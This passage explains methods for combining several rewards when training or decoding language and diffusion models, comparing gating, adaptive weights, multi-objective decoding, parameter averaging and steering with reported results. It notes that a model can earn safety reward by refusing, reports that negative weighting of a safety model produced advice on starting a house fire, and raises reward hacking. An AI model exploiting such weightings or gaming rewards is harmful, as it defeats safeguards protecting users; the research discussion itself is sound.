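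All these secondary rewards were artificial, and the primary reward was always the harder one to earn. Safety is often easier to earn than helpfulness, because a model can be safe by refusing. If safety is the primary reward and helpfulness the secondary, a refusal earns 1/(1 + λ), while an attempt that is always helpful but safe with probability q earns q on average. With λ = 1, training favours the attempt whenever q is above 50%. A developer who wants attempts only when they are at least 95% likely to be safe needs a λ of about 0.05. Gating prevents an unsafe answer from earning credit for helpfulness, but λ still determines how risky an attempt can be before training favours refusal.

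### Changing the weights during training

Yuan and colleagues also attribute the takeover to the way developers combine rewards, but their method doesn't name a primary reward. It recalculates the weights as training proceeds. For each reward it keeps a running average and standard deviation, then multiplies three factors:

- shortfall: softplus(5 × (average of all the rewards − this reward's average))
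- volatility: 1 + this reward's standard deviation / its average
- progress: softplus(−5 × the latest change in this reward's average).

Here softplus(t) = log(1 + e^t), a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative t and close to t for large positive t. The method rescales the products so that the weights average 1. A reward gains weight if it lags behind the others, varies a lot or has stopped improving.

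Suppose three 0-or-1 rewards for accuracy, format and length have steady averages of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. The weights are then 2.60, 0.20 and 0.20. A wrong answer with perfect format and length earns 0.40, while a correct answer that fails the other two checks earns 2.60. With equal weights of 1, they would earn 2 and 1.

Yuan and colleagues' experiments suggest that adapting the weights matters more than the choice of starting weights. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, trained on mathematics with fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the other two rewards, averaged 45.9% accuracy. Starting from those weights and then adapting them raised the average to 57.4%. Keeping a permanent preference for accuracy while adapting the weights gave 60.2%, about the same as the 60.7% from adaptation with no preference.

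The training algorithm also made a large difference. With fixed equal weights, accuracy was 52.5% under GDPO and 54.3% under PPO, but 37.5% under GRPO. Adaptive weights raised accuracy to 57.2% under GDPO and 57.8% under PPO. Much of the shortfall under GRPO may therefore come from normalising the total within each group, which fits Li and colleagues' explanation of why small weights fail.

On questions that require cited sources, replacing fixed weights with adaptive ones raised Llama-3.1-8B's correctness score from 37.4 to 65.7 and its citation score from 81.0 to 85.4. On open-ended prompts, with rewards for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average score rose only from 78.9 to 79.5. Those three rewards were highly correlated, so improving one mostly improved the others.

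### Gating or adaptive weights

The two accounts agree that individually sound rewards can combine into a bad objective, that the model learns the easy reward first, and that equalising scales isn't enough. They also agree that once the easy reward dominates early in training, the effect is hard to reverse. Yuan and colleagues argue that once shortcuts fill the groups, too few correct answers remain for training to reinforce. This is supported by one of Li and colleagues' baselines, which used constrained training that required half the answers to earn the secondary reward. The secondary reward's multiplier fell to zero within about twenty steps of exceeding that target, leaving correctness as the only reward, but the model never recovered in most of the Qwen mathematics runs.

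Gating gives no credit to an answer that earns only the secondary reward, while adaptive weights give it less credit as correctness falls behind. That reduction could restore the hard behaviour if it comes early enough. However, when a group contains no correct answers, GRPO's normalisation cancels the overall scale of the remaining weights, however small they are. GDPO has this problem to a lesser degree because its last normalisation covers the whole batch.

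Neither paper tested the other's method. The most informative comparison would use Li and colleagues' negative-answer reward. Negative answers were rare at the start, so adaptive weighting would treat them as a lagging objective and probably encourage them, while gating would reward them only when they were correct. The comparison would need long runs, because Qwen3-30B collapsed late, and results on problems the model almost never solves, where the two methods should differ most.

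A second comparison could use objectives with no obvious order, such as helpfulness and coherence. To use gating, researchers would have to choose a primary reward arbitrarily and set a threshold for passing it. Li and colleagues list handling several primary rewards as an unsolved problem. Adaptive weights require neither a primary reward nor a threshold, but using them assumes that every lagging reward should get more weight.

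## Combining models while text is being generated

A developer who trains on a weighted sum of rewards has to fix the weights before training starts. If users want different balances, each balance needs its own model, and three objectives with weights in steps of 0.1 already allow 66 balances. The developer can instead train one model per objective and combine the models during generation, so that a user can change the weights from one answer to the next. In theory this works as well as training on the weighted sum, because the geometric pool of the separately trained policies is the optimal policy for the averaged reward. But that identity applies to whole answers, and language models generate one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

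### Multi-objective decoding

The method of Shi and colleagues, multi-objective decoding, repeats four steps for every token:

1. Give each tuned model the prompt and the text so far, and read off its probabilities for the next token.
2. Take the weighted average of the logarithms of those probabilities.
3. Exponentiate the averages and rescale them to sum to one.
4. Choose a token and add it to the text.

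Suppose an answer about cleaning products has reached "Bleach and ammonia", and the models consider three next words:

| Next word | Helpfulness model | Safety model | Pool, equal weights | Pool, 80% helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| react | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| should | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| are | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

Shi and colleagues always took the most likely token, which would be "should" at equal weights and "react" at 80% weight. The models must divide text into the same tokens, but they can differ in size.

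In the 2024 experiments with LLaMA2-7B, the method's Pareto front for summaries of Reddit posts was mostly above the fronts from averaging the models' parameters and from retraining on each weighted sum. For an assistant meant to be helpful, harmless and funny, the method did better than parameter averaging on every pair of objectives, and its overall reward was 12.8% higher when all three had equal weight. Retraining did better than the method on the trade-off between harmlessness and humor.

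Shi and colleagues also combined three models that other researchers had trained for different purposes, one of them for coding:

| Model | Reasoning | Mathematics | Toxicity (lower is better) | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model, 7B | 49.1 | 33.0 | 5.0 | 41.7 |
| Safety model, 13B | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 26.2 |
| General-quality model, 13B | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| Pool, equal weights | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 22.0 |
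| Pool, 75% coding model | 53.0 | 44.0 | 0.6 | 45.1 |

With 75% of the weight on the coding model, the pool beat that model on all four measures. At equal weights, the pool scored lower on coding than any of its members. These models had different sizes and no common reference policy, so the equivalence between pooling policies and averaging rewards doesn't apply to them, and a developer has to find good weights by trial and error.

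Weights can also be negative, as long as they sum to one. With weights of 5 on a helpfulness model and −4 on a safety model, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, and the combined model gave enthusiastic advice on starting a house fire. Anyone who can run both models and choose the weights can therefore use a safety model to make the output more harmful. A developer who offers adjustable weights should probably control their range.

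### Multiplying tokens and multiplying answers

Suppose two models each give the first token *a* a probability of 0.5 and *b* the other 0.5. After *a* there are two possible continuations. Model 1 gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and model 2 gives them 0.1 and 0.9. After *b* the models agree on everything. With equal weights, the results are:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Token-level pool | Whole-answer pool |
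|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, first continuation | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| *a*, second continuation | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| *b* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.625 |

In the whole-answer pool, each answer beginning with *a* gets √(0.45 × 0.05) = 0.15 and *b* gets 0.50 before rescaling. Rescaling then gives *a* a total of 0.30/0.80 = 0.375. The token-level pool gives *a* 0.5, because both models assign the same probabilities to the first token and differ only on later tokens.

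The difference comes from rescaling at every step. After *a*, the geometric averages of the two continuations sum to only 2 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6, and dividing by 0.6 to make them sum to 1 removes the effect of the disagreement. Multiplying the 0.6 back in gives *a* 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 against 0.50 for *b*, as in the whole-answer pool. The gap can grow much larger over long answers. If *a* led to ten such disagreements in a row, the whole-answer pool would give it about 0.6%, while the token-level pool would still give it 50%.

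The token-level pool's figure of 0.5 is more sensible if the two continuations are just two wordings of the same point, because the models then agree about the content. In that case, the token-level pool happens to avoid the marginalisation problem from the paraphrase example. But if the developer wants the policy that training on the averaged reward would give, only the whole-answer pool is right.

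Chan, Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with GPT-2 in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026). They multiplied the model's probabilities under two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", to find physicists who were also authors. The token-level product put too much probability on bland phrases such as "a great guy", whose words are all fairly likely under both prompts, and too little on "Carl Sagan". They then scored 200 completions under a prompt that asked directly for a physicist and author. The scores correlated at 0.958 with the product of whole-answer probabilities and at 0.090 with the token-level product.

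Calculating the whole-answer pool exactly would require summing over every possible text. Sequential Monte Carlo approximates it by generating several drafts in parallel. At each step, it extends each draft with a token from the token-level pool and multiplies the draft's weight by the sum of the pool's values before rescaling, such as the 0.6 above. When the weights become very unequal, the algorithm copies high-weight drafts and drops low-weight ones. As the number of drafts grows, the results converge to the whole-answer pool.

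Chan and colleagues used ten drafts to combine two prompts for the same model. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in percent, with equal weights:

| Task | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 37.1 | 35.9 | 37.5 | 41.2 | 43.2 |
| Database queries | 36.8 | 36.9 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 42.4 |
| Structured data (JSON) | 83.3 | 86.1 | 86.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
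| School mathematics | 72.1 | 73.6 | 73.4 | 78.1 | 76.5 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 45.5 | 58.3 | 49.7 | 54.5 | 57.2 |

An exact linear pool can't beat its best member on accuracy, because its chance of a correct answer is the weighted average of the members' chances. Where the table shows the linear pool slightly ahead, the difference reflects approximation and noise. The geometric pool can beat its best member if the members' correct answers overlap more than their mistakes do. It gained little when one prompt was much better than the other, as on MMLU.

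Correcting the token-level error contributes to that advantage. With the geometric pool and the minimum, accuracy tended to rise with the first few extra drafts and was stable beyond ten. When Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, sorted words, the token-level product scored 26.2%, no higher than the better prompt. The corrected product scored 28.5%, though the margins of error overlap slightly. The correction is slow. On JSON, Llama by itself took 0.33 seconds per example, compared with 1.9 seconds with token-level pooling and 4.6 seconds with ten drafts. Models with different tokenizers have to be combined byte by byte, which took 76 to 155 seconds.

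### Steering with value models and safety critics

A developer can also leave the policy alone and steer it with scores. At each token, the reference policy proposes some candidates, a value model scores the text that each would produce, and the developer adds the score, divided by β, to the candidate's log-probability. With the right kind of value, this produces exactly the optimal policy for the reward. The right kind is

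V = β log( average of exp(r/β) ),

where the average is over the reference policy's ways of finishing the answer. It is higher than the plain average of the reward because it allows for the steering still to come, which will favor the better continuations.

With two rewards, the obvious approach is to add the two values. Take β = 1 and two unfinished answers, each with two equally likely continuations:

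| Unfinished answer | Rewards of its continuations | Each value | Sum of values | True value of the summed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) or (0, 2) | 1.43 | 2.87 | 2.00 |
| B | (2, 2) or (0, 0) | 1.43 | 2.87 | 3.33 |

Each value is log((e² + 1)/2), or 1.43. For A, the sum is too high, since neither continuation does well on both objectives and each has a total reward of only 2. For B, the sum is too low, because steering can make the continuation worth 4 much more likely. The two value models give A and B identical scores because neither model measures whether the continuations that are good for one objective are also good for the other.

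*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) gives the exact error for weighted averages of rewards. The true value is the weighted average of the values minus a correction, which grows as the two policies' later choices diverge. For A, the average is 1.43 and the correction is 0.43, so the true value of the averaged reward is 1. The correction is minus the logarithm of the rescaling sum, which is 0.65 here. Value models and token-level pooling therefore go wrong for the same reason. Each tuned model's next-token probabilities already contain its value for each candidate, so averaging the logarithms of those probabilities also averages the values.

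The correction can be learned. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends it to any function of several rewards and proves that the correction is the optimal value function of another task. Learning it for every combination would bring back the training that this approach was meant to avoid. Some combinations need no correction, and *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (2023) proves this for tasks whose rewards differ only at the end. One can check that the "either-or" reward behind the linear pool is such a case, because its exponential is a weighted sum of the separate rewards' exponentials, and the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages.

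Plain averages of the reward do add, for any set of rewards. Many value models predict these averages, which for both A and B would be 1 for each objective and 2 for the total. But the averages don't account for later steering, so they don't distinguish B from A. Safety critics that output probabilities have a similar problem, because the separate chances of two successes don't determine the chance of both.

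One way out is to score finished answers, for which rewards add exactly. *Swiss-Knife* (2026), which classifies methods by how much text they score at a time, puts best-of-N (generating several complete answers and keeping the best) at that end of the range and multi-objective decoding at the level of single tokens. Between the two, Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *DeAL*, had the base model continue each candidate for a fixed number of tokens and then scored the longer text with a reward model. The percentages of acceptable answers were:

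| Steering | Harmless, on harmful questions | Harmless, on Anthropic's prompts | Helpful, on Anthropic's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 40 | 33 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 63 | 43 | 60 |
| Harmlessness reward | 100 | 57 | 23 |
| Helpfulness reward | 20 | 37 | 77 |
| Reward for both | 100 | 67 | 67 |

Steering toward only one objective made the other worse, but steering toward both avoided most of that loss. All the percentages are consistent with test sets of 30 prompts, so small differences mean little. The method also takes a lot of computation. In an experiment on summaries, Huang and colleagues compared five candidates with 32 tokens of lookahead each, which meant generating about 160 extra tokens for every token kept.

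Another remedy is to train one value model on the combined objective, so that it can learn whether success on one objective coincides with success on the others. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) used process reward models, which score an answer step by step, to choose among candidate next steps. A single such model covering several domains improved every objective compared with unsteered generation. But a value model trained for one set of weights isn't exact for another, so the developer loses some of the flexibility that made steering attractive.

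### Averaging the models' parameters

Running several models for every token multiplies the computation needed for each answer. Rewarded Soups, which Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids this by combining the tuned models into one, averaging their parameters according to the weights the user gives each model. The models must have the same architecture and normally start from the same reference policy.

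Averaging the tuned models' parameters is identical to multi-objective decoding if the models differ only in the final linear layer. Averaging that layer's parameters averages the scores it gives each token, and therefore the log-probabilities up to a constant. When the earlier layers also differ, the two methods are no longer equivalent, and Shi and colleagues prove that the best policy for a weighted reward may not lie anywhere on the path between the models' parameters.

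Averaging the parameters of two models can fail even when the models behave identically. In an extreme example, two sets of parameters in a transformer's attention layer, called queries and keys, affect the output only through their product, so flipping the signs of both leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. But averaging the original with the flipped copy sets both to zero, which breaks the layer. Fine-tuning from a shared start seldom moves parameters that far. For small changes, a network's output is nearly a linear function of its parameters, so averaging parameters should give nearly the same result as averaging log-probabilities.

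### Comparisons of the methods

Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) make the most useful recent comparison in *Evolutionary Soups*. They used LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023, on three tasks: answering risky questions, judged on helpfulness and safety; summarizing news, judged on quality, faithfulness and similarity to the source; and acting as an assistant, judged on harmlessness, helpfulness and humor. They tried 11 sets of weights for the first task and 21 for each of the others. Retraining a model for each set of weights required 53 models, while the methods that train one model per objective needed eight.

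Their own method also starts from those eight models. A small network looks at the text and decides, layer by layer, how much of each tuned model to use. An evolutionary algorithm produces a population of such networks with different trade-offs, and the user's weights select one. The table shows the weighted average of the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over all the weightings:

| Method | Risky questions | Summaries | Assistant | Training, GPU-hours | Models run per token |
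|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged parameters | 0.750 | 0.665 | 0.701 | 152 | 1 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 0.751 | 0.670 | 0.700 | 152 | one per objective |
| Retraining for each weighting | 0.709 | 0.659 | 0.746 | 944 | 1 |
| One model told the weights in its prompt | 0.491 | 0.585 | 0.671 | 45 | 1 |
| Evolutionary Soups | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.732 | 502 | one per objective |

Averaging parameters and averaging log-probabilities performed about equally well, so the 12.8% advantage from 2024 did not recur. One possible reason is that Kong and colleagues trained only low-rank adapters, which are small add-ons to a frozen model, and this may have kept the changes close to linear. The adapters also need little extra memory, since each adds 0.19 GB to a 14 GB model. On this evidence, averaging the parameters is preferable, because multi-objective decoding still has to run two or three models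 for every token.

The table probably understates how well retraining works. When all the weight is on safety, retraining on the weighted sum is the same task as training the safety model, yet the retrained model scored 0.65 on the risky questions and the safety model scored 0.96. Kong and colleagues ran retraining only once per weighting, and that run evidently went badly. With a weight of 0.4 or more on helpfulness, retraining beat both kinds of averaging at every setting. At equal weights it scored 0.59, compared with 0.52 for averaged parameters and 0.46 for multi-objective decoding.

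That last figure is poor. The helpfulness and safety models scored 0.98 and 0.96 on their own objectives, and no normalised score is below zero, so picking one of the two models at random for each prompt (the linear pool) would have scored at least 0.49 at equal weights. A developer who cares only about average reward could have done better with the linear pool. This is consistent with the theory, because the geometric pool is optimal only when the KL penalty is included, and these scores leave it out.

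The weights a user states may also be the wrong weights for combining models. Kong and colleagues found that setting the merging proportions equal to the user's weights lost up to 24.7% of the attainable score on summaries. Their method instead picks a network by its measured results, which accounts for part of the method's lead.

To compare whole Pareto fronts, researchers often use the hypervolume, which *UniARM* (2026) describes as the volume of the space of scores that a set of solutions dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. It is larger when the solutions are better and more widely spread. On the risky questions, Evolutionary Soups had a hypervolume of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a similar system trained by gradient descent and 0.65 for one that used a single set of proportions for all layers. With Qwen2-7B, its advantage was much smaller, at 0.89 compared with 0.85 and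 0.87 for the other two systems. Deciding layer by layer may therefore matter less for other models.

For the assistant, each reinforcement learning run took about 24 GPU-hours, whether it used one reward or a weighted sum. A developer who needs only one weighting can train one model on the sum in about 24 GPU-hours, instead of three models in about 72. At that rate, combining models saves training compute only if the developer needs more weightings than there are objectives.

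All these scores come from the same reward models that guided the training, so they could reflect reward hacking as well as real improvement. Kong and colleagues had another language model judge some of their method's answers, and its ratings agreed closely with the scores. They did not run a full human evaluation.

### Image diffusion models

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. At each step the model specifies a Gaussian distribution over slightly cleaner images, with a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ². The weighted product of Gaussians is another Gaussian, so the geometric pool of several models has an exact formula:

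1/σ² = w₁/σ₁² + … + wₙ/σₙ²

μ = σ² × (w₁μ₁/σ₁² + … + wₙμₙ/σₙ²).

For a single pixel, suppose one model has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 6 and a variance of 3. With equal weights, the pool has a variance of 1.5 and a mean of 3, which is closer to the mean of the more certain model.

The formula is exact for each step, but the resulting product may not be exact for the finished image. In *DeRaDiff*, Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) call their use of the formula a stepwise approximation. As with text, the approximation leaves out the rescaling constants. For two models with equal weights and variances, the constant at a step is exp(−d²/8), where d is the distance between their means in standard deviations. If d at each step were the same for every partly generated image, the constants would cancel out. Otherwise, the stepwise pool gives too much probability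 to images on which the models disagree during generation.

The approximation seems to work well in at least one use. Manujith and colleagues mixed a tuned model with its reference, which should have the same effect as training with a stronger KL penalty. For example, giving the tuned model half the weight should have the same effect as doubling β. They compared the mixtures with versions of SDXL, an open image model, that they had trained at the stronger penalties. Over 15 pairs of penalties, the average gap on PickScore, a reward model for images, was 0.00036, about a quarter of the scores' standard deviation. They prove that the formula extends to several rewards, but these tests involved only one tuned model at a time. Two models tuned for conflicting rewards would probably disagree more than a model and its reference do.

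Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, use the same sampling procedure and prove that it is exact for a different objective. This objective scores each step by the expected final reward if the original, untuned model completed the remaining steps. Because these expectations are all taken under the same fixed model, the expectation of a weighted sum of rewards equals the weighted sum of their expectations, and the product of the tuned models is exactly optimal for that sum. However, the step-level objective ignores later steering, as plain value models do for text, and it is not the usual objective for finished images.

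In their experiment, Zhang and colleagues combined two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, one tuned to match the prompt and the other to look attractive. With equal weights, the results were:

| Method | Match to prompt | Attractiveness | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 | −0.15 | 5.1 |
| Averaged parameters | 0.38 | 0.04 | 5.1 |
| Product at each step | 0.61 | 0.26 | 10.1 |
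| CoDe, steering with rewards | 0.60 | 0.01 | 185.3 |
| RGG, steering with rewards | 0.23 | 0.23 | 121.6 |

The product did better than averaged parameters on both measures but took twice the computing time. In the language-model comparison, the two methods performed equally well. All the prompts were about unusually colored objects, and Zhang and colleagues took the scores for the two steering methods from an earlier paper. They didn't train a model on the weighted reward itself, so the experiment can't show how much of the possible improvement the product achieved.
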